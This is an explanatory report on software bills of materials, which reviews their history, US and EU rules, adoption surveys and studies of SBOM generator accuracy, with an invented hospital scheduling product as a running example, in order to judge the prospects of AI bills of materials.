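# Will Bills of Materials for AI Models and Agents Work? The Evidence from Software SBOMs

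## What a software bill of materials is and how it is meant to reduce risk

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components and the relationships between them. It is meant to let people who build, buy or run the program find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw in one component affects them. In a 2021 executive order, the US government called it "analogous to a list of ingredients on food packaging" (Federal Register, 2021). Governments and standards bodies are now extending the idea to AI models, datasets and agents as AI bills of materials (AIBOMs). SBOMs have been in use for years, so their record is the best available evidence on whether AIBOMs will work.

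A list is needed because developers write only part of a program themselves and assemble the rest from code that other people publish. *Building resilient medical technology supply chains with a software bill of materials* (Carmody, Coravos and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 audit of more than 1,100 commercial codebases, 96% of which contained third-party components. *Challenges of Producing Software Bill of Materials for Java* (Balliu, Baudry and colleagues, 2023) counted between 3 and 749 outside components in each of 26 open-source Java projects. One project, a library for sending web requests, has about 29,000 lines of its own code and uses 109 outside components. Its developers declared 40 of those, and the other 69 were included because at least one of the 40 needed them.

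### Components, dependencies, identifiers and hashes

An invented product makes the vocabulary easier to follow. Suppose that a company named Fernhill sells hospitals a scheduling program, WardPlan 4.2, which the hospitals run on their own servers. It has six components:

```
WardPlan 4.2.0
├── web-framework 6.0.1
├── database-driver 3.3.0
├── calendar 2.1.4
└── report-builder 5.1.0
    └── pdf-writer 2.8.3
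        └── image-decoder 1.4.2
```

A component is a unit of software that its supplier defines and releases as one thing, such as a library, a finished product or a single file. The first four components here are direct dependencies, which Fernhill's developers chose. The last two are transitive dependencies, which WardPlan uses only because another of its components needs them. Formally, if Y includes X and X includes Z, then Y includes Z. Fernhill's developers may never have heard of image-decoder, three levels down, but it runs inside their product. Real programs go deeper, and Balliu and colleagues mention a widely used Java database library with a component at the fourth level.

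Names don't reliably identify components, because companies merge and open-source developers copy projects and develop the copies separately. An SBOM therefore also gives a component identifier, a standard name that a computer can look up in a database. Two common identifiers are CPE (Common Platform Enumeration), the naming scheme of the US National Vulnerability Database, and the package URL, or purl. A purl puts the package system, name and version on one line, as in `pkg:maven/org.example/image-decoder@1.4.2`, where Maven is a package system for Java.

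A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A recipient can use it to check that the file on the server is the one on the list, not an altered copy with the same name and version.

### Where the idea came from

*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces bills of materials from First World War engineering drawings that itemized the parts of weapons to the IBM database that tracked millions of parts for the Apollo program. A manufacturer with such a record can find every product that contains a defective part. Software developers first adopted the practice largely to track licenses.

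Health care helped turn the SBOM into a security measure. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted more than a third of the UK's National Health Service trusts by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. In June 2017 a task force of the US health department recommended that manufacturers and developers create SBOMs. Carmody and colleagues argue that hospitals with a list of the software in their equipment could have found the exposed machines sooner. This is a plausible guess, but they concede that the peer-reviewed literature contained little data on SBOMs in health care.

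In July 2018 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, began a series of public meetings on what it called software component transparency. Volunteers from industry formed working groups on the contents, uses and file formats of a software bill of materials. Another group ran a trial with medical device makers and the hospitals that used their devices.

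On May 12, 2021, President Biden issued an executive order giving the Department of Commerce 60 days to publish the minimum elements of an SBOM. He also ordered federal guidance on secure software that would cover giving purchasers an SBOM for each product. Most of the thinking on minimum elements was already done. NTIA's staff built on it, took comments for about two weeks, and interviewed 32 federal officials. The result, the Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), set out seven data fields. The federal position on requiring SBOMs has since softened. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, White House budget director Vought (2026) let agencies choose whether their contracts require an SBOM on request.

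| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Supplier name | Who creates, defines and identifies the component |
| Component name | The name that the original supplier gave it |
| Version | The supplier's label for this release, as distinct from earlier ones |
| Other unique identifiers | A CPE, purl or similar key for looking the component up |
| Dependency relationship | Which piece of software includes this component |
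| Author of SBOM data | Who wrote this entry |
| Timestamp | When the author assembled the data |

The author of an SBOM entry and the supplier of the component it describes can be different parties. In a briefing earlier that year, NTIA (2021) illustrated this with a fictional application from a company called Acme. The application includes Bob's browser, which includes Carol's compression engine. Bob wrote the entry for his browser, but Acme wrote the entry for Carol's engine. A reader may want to trust that entry a little less than one Carol wrote herself.

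None of the seven fields describes a component's quality or safety. The Department of Commerce deliberately left out vulnerability data and recommended tracking it separately. An SBOM describes one build at one moment, but researchers keep finding new flaws in software that has not changed. In 2021 the department recommended the hash but did not include it in the minimum. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the current version from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners abroad, adds it.

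Beyond the fields, the department set rules of practice, one of which matters a good deal for AI. An author who cannot trace all the dependencies must mark the gap, so that readers can distinguish a component with no further dependencies from one whose dependencies the author does not know. A gap marked this way is a declared unknown. If the author marks nothing, readers should assume that the data are incomplete.

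### The two formats

Two file formats dominate, and they began with different purposes. A community of developers released the first version of SPDX (originally Software Package Data Exchange) in August 2011 to describe software packages and their licenses. It became an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962, in 2021. OWASP, a software security foundation, released CycloneDX in March 2018, mainly to address vulnerabilities in components. The standards body Ecma International adopted it in 2024 as ECMA-424. The Department of Commerce had accepted a third format, SWID tags, but CISA dropped it in 2026 because few tools supported it.

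Both surviving formats can carry all seven fields. The entry for WardPlan's image-decoder might look like this in CycloneDX, following the layout of a real file that Balliu and colleagues reproduce:

```
"components": [
  {
    "type": "library",
    "supplier": { "name": "Image Decoder Project" },
    "group": "org.example",
    "name": "image-decoder",
    "version": "1.4.2",
    "purl": "pkg:maven/org.example/image-decoder@1.4.2",
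    "bom-ref": "pkg:maven/org.example/image-decoder@1.4.2",
    "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...71ab" } ]
  }
],
"dependencies": [
  {
    "ref": "pkg:maven/org.example/pdf-writer@2.8.3",
    "dependsOn": [ "pkg:maven/org.example/image-decoder@1.4.2" ]
  }
]
```

The last lines record that pdf-writer needs image-decoder. Similar lines link pdf-writer to report-builder and report-builder to WardPlan, and a program can follow these links from any component up to the product. The author and timestamp appear once, at the top of the file.

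### From a list to a patch

An SBOM reduces risk only if the supplier generates and delivers it, and the recipient matches it against published advisories, decides which matches matter, and acts on those. Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed picture can make any version of image-decoder before 1.4.5 run an attacker's code. The flaw receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. WardPlan lets patients attach a photograph of their referral letter, and report-builder prints the photographs in the daily clinic list. The hospital is therefore exposed through image-decoder, a component that neither it nor Fernhill selected.

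Fernhill is responsible for generating the list. If its tool runs while the product is being built, it can record all six components as they end up in the finished program. A tool that reads only the file in which developers declare their own choices would list just four. That shorter list could still have met the 2021 minimum, which required only the top-level dependencies, with enough detail for a reader to trace the rest. The hospital would then have had to obtain SBOMs for report-builder and pdf-writer from two different suppliers. A missing entry is also hard to notice. If a list is complete and contains no match for a new flaw, the hospital can rule that product out, but it can't do so if the list may be missing components.

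Next, the file has to reach someone who will use it. Fernhill could ship it with the program or post it at a web address specific to version 4.2. Either works if the hospital's security staff can get the file and load it into their tools. But if the hospital has only the SBOM for version 4.1, which the purchasing department received with the contract, and that version had no PDF feature, a search will miss the components added for that feature in version 4.2. This is why the Department of Commerce asked for a new SBOM with every new build.

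The hospital's tool automatically looks up each identifier from the SBOM in a vulnerability database and checks whether the version falls in the affected range. Image-decoder matches because its version, 1.4.2, is older than 1.4.5, and the dependency lines show that WardPlan uses it. This depends on the SBOM and the database using the same name. If Fernhill's tool had written "imgdecoder" and left out the purl, the search would probably have missed it. A looser search that accepts similar names will report flaws that belong to unrelated software.

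A match shows that the flawed component is present, but not that an attacker can use it. One question is reachability, meaning whether the program can actually call the vulnerable code. If WardPlan had used image-decoder only to print the hospital's own logo, no outsider could have fed it a malformed picture. Fernhill is better placed than the hospital to know this, and it can publish the answer as a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a supplier's statement on whether a listed vulnerability affects its product. For WardPlan, the correct status is "affected". The Department of Commerce cited vendor data suggesting that only a small share of vulnerable components have a security impact where they run. If that is right, a hospital that treats every match as urgent will waste most of its effort, and if it learns to ignore matches, it will eventually miss one that matters.

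The hospital cannot then fix the flaw alone, because image-decoder is built into Fernhill's product. Fernhill has to rebuild WardPlan with version 1.4.5 of image-decoder, and may first have to wait for a release of pdf-writer that accepts that version. The hospital then has to test and install the update, and can switch off photo attachments in the meantime. Health care organizations have left available updates uninstalled before. Carmody and colleagues describe critical outages at several of them caused by flaws in JBoss, an open-source component. Some of the updates that fixed these flaws had been available for ten years. An SBOM might have shown those organizations where they were using JBoss, but they would still have had to install the updates themselves.

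All five steps must work, so modest failure rates compound. If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, the hospital would close the hole this way about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). These figures are only an illustration, but they show why even an encouraging study of one step cannot establish whether SBOMs reduce risk.

The hospital may also get the same patch in other ways. Fernhill may keep an SBOM for its own use, spot the flaw and send out an update before the hospital checks anything, or a security test at the hospital may find the component. The value of an SBOM to the hospital is the time it saves or the certainty it adds compared with these alternatives. The process also depends on somebody having published the flaw. The Department of Commerce acknowledged that several prominent attacks had targeted the tools that developers use to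 build software, and a list of components would not have stopped them.

### The parts of an AI system

Now suppose WardPlan 5 comes with an assistant that reads patients' messages and reschedules their appointments. Fernhill's list would need entries for things the 2021 fields do not cover.

Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's code, determine how the model behaves. A training dataset is the collection of examples a developer uses to compute those numbers. Fine-tuning produces new weights by training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, more specialized dataset. For example, Fernhill might fine-tune a published model on old appointment messages. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, rather than only returning an answer. A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call, such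 as one that searches the hospital's calendar or one that sends a text message.

Some tools run on other companies' servers and are never part of the product the hospital installs. The Department of Commerce faced this problem with ordinary software in 2021 and left calls to third-party services for future work.

Proposals to document these parts began before the executive order. Zhang and colleagues date the first two, "datasheets" for datasets and "model cards" for models, to 2018. Both are structured descriptions of what a dataset or model contains and what it is for. Bill of materials formats added fields for models and data later, CycloneDX in June 2023 and SPDX in 2024. In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published minimum elements for an SBOM for AI. CISA's general update two months later added no AI fields.

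## Who produces SBOMs, who asks for them and who uses them

Fernhill could report that it "has SBOMs" if its build system generates one for every release, even if nobody outside the company sees them. The hospital could report the same if its purchasing department keeps one in a folder. Surveys often count both as adoption, so it helps to separate four activities: generating SBOMs, delivering or publishing them, receiving them from suppliers, and using them in routine work.

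Estimates of SBOM adoption vary widely depending on what is measured. In 2022 the Linux Foundation, which hosts the SPDX format, surveyed 412 organizations. *SBOM Challenges for Developers* (2025) reports that 76% of them were working on SBOM adoption. *Wild SBOMs* (2025) reports from the same survey that 20% were producing SBOMs and 40% were consuming them.

### Four measures of uptake

The fullest recent survey is ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, collected 334 responses at the end of 2025. About 65% came from organizations with more than 250 employees, and more than 80% from companies that the EU's new Cyber Resilience Act directly affects. These companies have more reason than most to work on SBOMs, so the survey probably overstates uptake across the economy.

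Generating SBOMs has become common among such companies. Only 10% of ENISA's respondents said that they generate none. But more than half of the adopters were at an early stage. Of all respondents, 44% were running pilots or had adopted SBOMs in a limited way, 25% had adopted them broadly across their products, and 9% had a mature, fully automated process. Microenterprises and small companies reported mature processes far more often (23% and 25%) than large companies did (6%), but these two groups gave only about 50 of the responses. Many microenterprises also said that they provide SBOM tools or services, so some of the most mature adopters are probably SBOM providers.

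Vendors' figures need more caution because vendors sell products that address the problems they report. *Cloudsmith survey finds SBOM gaps before cyber law* (Knowles, 2026) covers a survey by Cloudsmith, which sells package management software. Only 25% of the engineering teams surveyed automatically generated and verified an SBOM at every build. Most did the work by hand, after an incident, or when an auditor asked. Black Duck, another vendor, reports in its BSIMM16 benchmark of corporate security programs that SBOM use continued to increase, especially among suppliers to the US government.

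Organizations share far fewer SBOMs than they generate. *JBomAudit*, by Xiao, Kirat and colleagues, found 47,042 SBOMs that developers had released with their own projects on Maven Central, the main public repository for Java packages. This is a count of files, and a project that releases often can account for many of them. The researchers also checked more than 1,000 Rust, Go, Python, JavaScript and C/C++ projects by hand and found no SBOMs released by the developers. Across 377,000 C/C++ projects on GitHub, they found four.

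Plugins for Java build tools make SBOMs easy to produce, and Java developers probably don't care more about transparency than other developers do. All but 43 of the files came from two such plugins. Once someone has added one, each new release can include an SBOM with no further work. The timing also suggests that convenience mattered. Few SBOMs appeared on Maven Central in the nine months after the 2021 executive order, and more began to appear in March 2022, when a new version of the CycloneDX format came out. The timing doesn't prove that the new version caused the increase, but it fits the dominance of the two plugins, both of which write CycloneDX.

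Even projects that use SBOM generators often don't publish the SBOMs. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) cites an earlier study of GitHub in which only 46% of such projects published them.

The best evidence on whether companies deliver SBOMs with commercial software comes from interviews. In *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption by Software Organizations*, Williams and Migues (2025) scored nine companies in the United States and Europe on 73 security tasks by interviewing 61 of their staff in 2022 and 2023. A company scored 0 for a task it had not started, 0.25 for one that was just emerging, and 1 for one it had fully implemented. All nine had mature security groups and were working on the security of their suppliers' code, so they should have been ahead of most, but they averaged 0.19 for delivering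 SBOMs. For comparison, Williams and Migues cite Black Duck's previous benchmark, BSIMM15, in which 21% of 121 organizations had adopted the nearest equivalent activity.

Buyers' answers match this. When ENISA asked how often organizations receive SBOMs with the commercial off-the-shelf software they buy, 39% answered "never", 39% "rarely" and only 2% "always". The SBOMs that do arrive are often shallower than buyers want. While 24% of respondents needed one that covered the full depth of dependencies, 14% received one. Nearly half (45%) said that at most a quarter of their suppliers met their SBOM requirements.

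BetaNews' *Supply chain worries drive adoption of SBOMs* reports that 60% of respondents to a survey by Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, require the businesses they work with to maintain an SBOM. In ENISA's survey, only 10% had mandatory SBOM requirements in their supplier contracts, although another 37% included SBOM requirements case by case. The results may differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. A supplier can maintain an SBOM without handing it over, and a customer can demand one in a questionnaire without putting it in the contract. ENISA's question measures more directly whether buyers actually get SBOMs.

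Use of SBOMs is the hardest activity to measure, and the lowest figure comes from the most careful method. Williams and Migues gave their nine companies an average score of 0.03 for consuming SBOMs. Because scores moved in steps of 0.25, this means one company had begun to look into it and the other eight had not started. In the Linux Foundation's survey of the same period, 40% of organizations reported consuming SBOMs. A survey respondent can just tick a box, while Williams and Migues usually asked several people at each company about the same task and questioned them about inconsistencies. Their sample is tiny, but I would not read the 40% as evidence of routine use.

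ENISA's later figures suggest that SBOM use has grown. About half of respondents (51%) had partly or fully automated a process for handling vulnerabilities that draws on SBOMs, yet most did not know whether or how their organizations consumed SBOMs. These answers are hard to reconcile, which is a reason not to rely on either. When asked more generally about the gap between generating SBOMs and using them, 44% called it moderate, 23% called it significant, and 7% said they had closed it.

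Much of this use is probably internal. A company that checks its own SBOMs against a vulnerability database counts as a user, and most of ENISA's respondents rarely or never received SBOMs with the commercial software they bought. So Fernhill may be making good use of its SBOM while the hospital has no copy to search.

### Who must give an SBOM to whom

Three sets of rules account for much of the official demand.

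| Rule | Who provides the SBOM | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | A software producer whose contract calls for one | The agency buying the software | At each agency's discretion since 2022 |
| US medical device law | The maker of a device that contains software and can connect to the internet | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Since March 2023 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer of a product with digital elements | A market surveillance authority that makes a reasoned request | In full from December 11, 2027 |

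Only under the first rule does the SBOM go to a customer, and then only if the customer asks.

Research papers often describe US procurement policy as stricter than it was. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), an account of a meeting of industry practitioners, says the 2021 executive order obliges every company that sells software to the federal government to issue a complete SBOM. But when the White House budget office put the order into practice, it told agencies that they "may" require an SBOM, depending on how critical the software was (Young, 2022, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*). Agencies did have to obtain an attestation, in which the supplier states that it followed secure development practices.

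In 2023 the council that writes federal procurement rules proposed a broader requirement. All contractors would have to maintain and provide a current SBOM for each piece of software they used to perform a contract, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FAR Council Proposes Pair of Major Cybersecurity Rules for Government Contracts*.

The January 2026 memorandum in which Vought left SBOM terms to the agencies therefore ended a government-wide requirement for attestations, not one for SBOMs. For cloud services, an agency that includes SBOM terms should ask for an SBOM of the software running in production. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) expects the ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government, because each agency can now ask for something different.

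Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers to give the FDA an SBOM when they apply to market a covered medical device. The SBOM must include commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The statute does not entitle hospitals to a copy. It would not cover WardPlan anyway, because US law does not treat appointment scheduling software as a medical device.

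The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the widest of the three rules, requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, covering at least the product's top-level dependencies. *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) notes that manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026, but most of the Act's other duties begin in December 2027.

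The Act gives few people a right to see the SBOM. Its annex on technical documentation, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, includes the SBOM only "further to a reasoned request from a market surveillance authority", and only if the authority needs it to check compliance. Manufacturers need not publish the SBOM, but if they choose to share it with users, they must say where users can find it.

If Fernhill sold WardPlan to a hospital in Lyon, it could meet the Act's minimum with a list of WardPlan's four direct dependencies. The hospital would have no right to see this list, which would not include image-decoder. Fernhill would have to use the SBOM when handling vulnerabilities and provide security updates, and the hospital would benefit by receiving the patches.

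In ENISA's survey, 43% of respondents said the Act had already significantly accelerated their investment in SBOM tools and automation, and another 29% reported a moderate influence. It is less clear how many will be ready in time. ENISA's summary gives the share that will reach the necessary level by the deadline as 79%, but in the detailed answers 57% expected to get there within about 18 months, 30% needed two years or more, and 12% could not say. The survey took place about two years before the deadline, so the 79% holds only if most of the 30% finish in almost exactly two years.

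### Why production has outrun use

A supplier can comply with most of these rules even if no customer ever opens the SBOM. Williams and Migues suspected that the people they interviewed still saw SBOMs as compliance "checkboxes" that nobody strictly enforced. In ENISA's survey, 28% of respondents, and 36% of those in large organizations, regarded SBOMs mainly as a mandatory burden, while 42% of all respondents called them a defensive necessity. Procurement teams negotiate with suppliers, but they accounted for only 5% of the answers about who mainly uses SBOMs, compared with 34% each for security teams and development teams.

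Participants in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* described suppliers that did not want questions about their SBOMs and sometimes "greenwashed" them to make it look as if their software had no security issues. Other participants had received SBOMs that did not match what they expected to find in the software. These anecdotes come from one meeting and don't establish how common the behavior is. They do show that a buyer who files an SBOM without checking it risks accepting one that is misleading or wrong.

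Recipients have also lacked tools. In interviews with 17 practitioners and a survey of 65 more, Xia and colleagues found little consumption of SBOMs and a need for better tools to support it. Stalnaker and colleagues surveyed 138 practitioners and also pointed to the need for better tools, along with ways to check an SBOM's contents and stronger incentives for adoption. Similar complaints remained in late 2025, when 58% of ENISA's respondents rated matching components to vulnerabilities as a serious barrier and 61% said the same of the availability or quality of suppliers' SBOMs. About 28% used a proprietary format or no standard format, which makes it harder for a recipient to load the file into its own system.

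Many organizations can find vulnerable components without an SBOM, because they run automated security scanners on third-party components as well as on their own code. The nine companies that scored 0.03 for consuming SBOMs scored 0.97 for using automated scanners. A company that can scan a component directly gains little from the supplier's SBOM. SBOMs matter most for products that the customer cannot easily inspect, such as a commercial program delivered without its source code, but suppliers of commercial software rarely provide them.

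Confidentiality helps explain their reluctance. A full component list shows competitors how a product is built, and attackers can search it for known flaws as easily as customers can. Practitioners told Xia and colleagues that they needed ways to share parts of an SBOM selectively, and participants in the 2025 summit still found it hard to pass SBOM information between suppliers and customers. The 2022 federal policy let suppliers either publish an SBOM or give it to the agency to keep. Private delivery protects the supplier but requires every customer to obtain, store and update its own copy.

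These problems make each other worse. Customers who receive few good SBOMs have little reason to buy tools for reading them, and if nobody reads the SBOMs, suppliers have little reason to improve them.

### Advocates and sceptics

Allan Friedman, who led much of the US government's work on SBOMs, said in a RedMonk conversation, *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), that awareness of SBOMs was widespread and that there was a fairly healthy set of tools. He said companies that once sold products only for SBOMs had changed course because "the point is not to have the SBOM, it's to use the SBOM". He called SBOMs basic hygiene and said nobody should expect them to solve every problem. Friedman has an interest in the market because he advises Spice Labs, a supply chain security company that sponsored the conversation.

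Sceptics doubt that SBOMs are worth the effort. Respondents to the Linux Foundation's 2022 survey questioned the industry's commitment to SBOMs and were unsure what value customers would get from them. Vought went further, calling the processes in the 2022 policy "unproven and burdensome" and saying that the policy put compliance ahead of real investment in security. His memorandum cites no measurements, and its main target was the attestation requirement. But his criticism about compliance fits what Williams and Migues heard from companies trying to meet federal requirements. "Unproven" is also a fair description of SBOMs, since so few customers have used them, though low use doesn't show that they fail when customers do use them.

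Friedman's case rests partly on principle rather than measured results. He says he took up the cause because he was indignant that companies would sell software to the government and to operators of critical infrastructure without being able to say what was in it. On that view, a supplier that cannot produce a component list has revealed a problem with its development process, even if the buyer would never search one. Vought objects to the cost, and a buyer could accept Friedman's principle but still decline to pay for a file its staff cannot use.

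## How complete and accurate SBOMs are

Developers usually create SBOMs with a generator, a program that reads a project's files and lists the components it recognizes. Which components it lists depends largely on the kind of file it reads.

### How a generator builds the list

The simplest starting point is the project file, in which developers declare the outside packages they want. WardPlan's might contain four lines:

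```
web-framework   == 6.0.1
database-driver >= 3.0
calendar        >= 2.1, < 3
report-builder  == 5.1.0
```

The file leaves out the two transitive dependencies, pdf-writer and image-decoder. For database-driver and calendar, it gives a range of acceptable versions instead of an exact one. *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that generators handle ranges differently. Syft and Trivy, two widely used open-source generators, silently dropped any package without an exact version, so they would list only two of WardPlan's six components. GitHub's built-in generator copied the range into the SBOM. Microsoft's SBOM Tool looked up the newest version in the range, which may not be the one Fernhill shipped. The problem is common, since only 46% of the packages declared in the usual Python project file had an exact version.

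A lock file solves both problems. The package manager works out which other packages the declared ones need, picks a version of each, and records the result in the lock file. WardPlan's lock file would list all six components with exact versions, and a generator would only have to copy them. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2026) shows the difference with gym, a popular Python library from OpenAI. Its project file declares 15 packages, of which Syft and Trivy found five. After the researchers created a lock file, both tools found 32.

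But a lock file covers only what the package manager installs. Suppose a Fernhill developer copied a file of date-handling code from an open-source project into WardPlan's own source. The lock file would have no entry for that code, so neither would an SBOM made from the lock file. A lock file can also list too much, because it may include packages that developers use only for testing. Yu and colleagues found that Trivy left these out, while Syft and GitHub's generator kept them. In JavaScript, 76% of the declared packages were for development only, so leaving them out shortens the list a great deal.

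Some generators run the package manager and build tools, which can show the versions that a build actually selects. The OSS Review Toolkit (ORT) mostly works this way. But running these tools may also run code from the project being examined, which a malicious project could exploit. Another generator, cdxgen, received a CVE after a user raised this risk. The results also reflect only the machine that ran the build. If WardPlan relies on a library that comes with the operating system, the hospital's server may have a different version from the one on Fernhill's machine.

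Lastly, a generator can examine the finished program, which is the only option for a hospital that has no source code. This works best for languages that record package names in the finished program. Java archives often contain small files that name the packages inside, and some generators can read similar records in Go and Rust programs. A C compiler, however, can copy a library's code into a program without recording the library's name. If a program downloads a plugin after it starts, the plugin is not in the installed file.

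### Measuring agreement and completeness

Researchers score SBOMs mainly in two ways. Jaccard similarity measures how far two tools agree. If A and B are the sets of components that the tools list, it is the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

```
J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

Recall measures completeness. It is the share of the true components, G, that a tool found, or |A ∩ G| / |G|.

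Suppose tool A lists web-framework, database-driver, calendar and report-builder. Tool B lists web-framework, database-driver, report-builder, pdf-writer and image-decoder. Three of the six distinct components appear in both lists, so the lists' Jaccard similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. Tool A finds four of WardPlan's six package-managed components, a recall of 67%, and tool B finds five, a recall of 83%.

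Now suppose tool B lists the same four components as tool A. Jaccard similarity rises to a perfect 1.0, but tool B's recall falls to 67%, and neither list includes image-decoder. Agreement between tools is therefore weak evidence that either is right. A tool can raise its recall by listing every component that might be present, so many studies also report precision, the share of listed components that are actually present. If tool A added a testing library that Fernhill doesn't ship, its precision would be 4/5, or 80%.

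All these scores depend on recognizing when two entries describe the same component. Java package names have two parts. Yu and colleagues found that Microsoft's tool joined the parts with a dot, Trivy joined them with a colon, and Syft used only the second part. A program that compares the names literally would count the same package as three different components.

### The first comparisons

In 2023, Balliu and colleagues ran six SBOM generators on 26 Java projects and used the package manager's output as the correct answer. The results varied considerably, even between two generators that the CycloneDX project provides.

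A year later, Yu and colleagues compared four generators (Syft, Trivy, GitHub's and Microsoft's) on 7,876 open-source projects in nine languages. They had no correct lists to check against, so they measured how much the tools agreed. For most projects, any two tools produced lists with little in common. GitHub's generator and Syft agreed most, but their lists still usually differed substantially.

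Yu and colleagues then read the tools' source code to find out why. Each tool interpreted project files with its own code, which handled only the common ways of writing them. None of the tools could parse a backslash that continues an entry on the next line, a problem that affected about 1.8% of the Python projects. The researchers showed that an attacker could exploit such gaps by writing a project file that hides a malicious or vulnerable package from the tools. A component could therefore be missing because someone hid it deliberately, although the usual explanation is carelessness or a weak tool.

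### What larger tests found in 2026

Agreement between tools has not improved much since. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six SBOM generators on 3,287 GitHub projects in October 2024, and ran updated versions a year later. For each pair of tools, they divided the number of matching packages by the length of the longer list. This score is never lower than Jaccard similarity, but it averaged only 8% for C and C++, 13% for Java and 10% for Python in the first run, and 7%, 9% and 8% in the second.

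Those averages make the better tools look worse than they are. ScanCode, one of the six, found none of the expected packages in a separate Python test, and its scores lower every average that includes it. Syft and cdxgen, by contrast, agreed on 64% of packages in Java projects. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from strict matching, which required two entries to agree on more than the name. When the researchers matched on names alone, agreement rose sharply for a few pairs of tools but barely changed for most.

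Updating a generator also changed its output. On average, a tool's 2025 list matched only about half of its 2024 list for the same project. A hospital that compares two of Fernhill's SBOMs could see dozens of components appear or vanish even if Fernhill had only updated its generator.

In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) tested four SBOM generators on 10,000 popular GitHub projects, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. To check the results, they built a reference list of the correct dependencies for a random sample of 600 projects. They installed the Python projects and recorded every package that was installed, asked the Maven build tool for each Java project's full set of dependencies, and read the lock files of the JavaScript projects. The table gives recall first and precision second.

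| Language | GitHub | Microsoft | Trivy | Syft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57.3% / 33.7% | 66.4% / 44.4% | 32.3% / 20.3% | 34.1% / 13.2% |
| Java | 38.2% / 46.8% | 98.4% / 79.3% | 54.9% / 55.7% | 36.9% / 55.7% |
| JavaScript | 86.7% / 88.2% | 80.3% / 87.9% | 26.5% / 65.1% | 40.0% / 63.8% |

No tool did well in all three languages. Microsoft's tool found nearly every Java dependency but missed a third of the Python ones, and more than half of the Python components it listed were not in the reference list. A longer list was not necessarily better. GitHub's tool listed more Python components than Microsoft's but found a smaller share of those in the reference list.

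The scores also depend on what researchers count as correct. Wang and colleagues built a reference list for 100 small Python projects from project files and the import statements in the code, and measured 24% recall for Microsoft's tool. Bhuiyan and colleagues measured 66% for the same tool, but they counted everything that the installation brought in. Neither figure is a reliable measure of the tool's general accuracy.

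Even when an SBOM lists a component, the entry may be incomplete or wrong. Wang and colleagues found that every tool filled in the few fields that the file formats require, so the files would pass a basic format check. But no tool got more than 20% of licenses right in the Python test. None of the 10,000 GitHub SBOMs that Bhuiyan and colleagues collected met the 2021 US minimum, because none included a supplier. Only 30% of those for Python projects gave a version for every direct dependency. Without a version, a search returns every vulnerability ever recorded for a package. When Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up version 77.0.3 of the Python package setuptools, they found two known vulnerabilities, but they got six when they left out the version.

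The same study found that every transitive dependency listed in GitHub's SBOMs had a version, but this result is misleading. When a direct dependency lacked a version, GitHub's generator left out everything beneath it. If Fernhill's SBOM gave no version for report-builder, it would also omit pdf-writer and image-decoder, and the remaining entries would look more complete as a result.

### Components that enter by other routes

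Reference lists from a package manager can't be used to test whether SBOM generators detect code added some other way. Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Poking Around in the Dark* by writing two small packages and adding them to test projects in Python, Java, Go, PHP, Rust and C, using each route the language allows. They therefore knew exactly what a correct SBOM should contain. They ran five generators on 45 tests, for 225 runs in all.

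| How the component got in | Which generators found it |
|---|---|
| Through a package manager | All five in most tests |
| As a source file copied into the project | None |
| In a folder reserved for outside code | All five for Go, none for PHP |
| Linked into the program during the build | cdxgen and Syft, for Java only |
| As a plugin loaded while the program runs | All five for Go; cdxgen and Syft for Java |
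| As the operating system's standard C library | None |

The tools did well on Go partly because the language records dependencies in its own management files even when a developer adds them by an unusual route. The results in the first row are also a best case, because Reichmann and colleagues supplied lock files where they could. Even so, Syft and Trivy missed the Python packages that had no exact version.

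The researchers used each tool's default settings, and some tools can find more with deeper analysis switched on. Their small test projects also can't show how often real software acquires code in these ways. They cite an industry analysis estimating that 12.3% of lines of code on GitHub in 2024 were copied and pasted, though developers may have copied some of those lines from their own work. If even a small part of this code came from outside projects, many products contain code that no ordinary SBOM would list.

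Some of these omissions result from disagreement about what counts as a component. Reichmann and colleagues read the 2021 US executive order as covering the standard libraries that come with a programming language, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as excluding them. Germany's cybersecurity agency would count code that a program loads while running, which the EU Act would leave out. Two tools could therefore each follow an official definition and still produce different lists. The researchers propose counting any externally sourced code that ships with the product or runs as part of it, because that code can introduce vulnerabilities. This definition fits the purpose of an SBOM, but it would require much more than the five generators can deliver.

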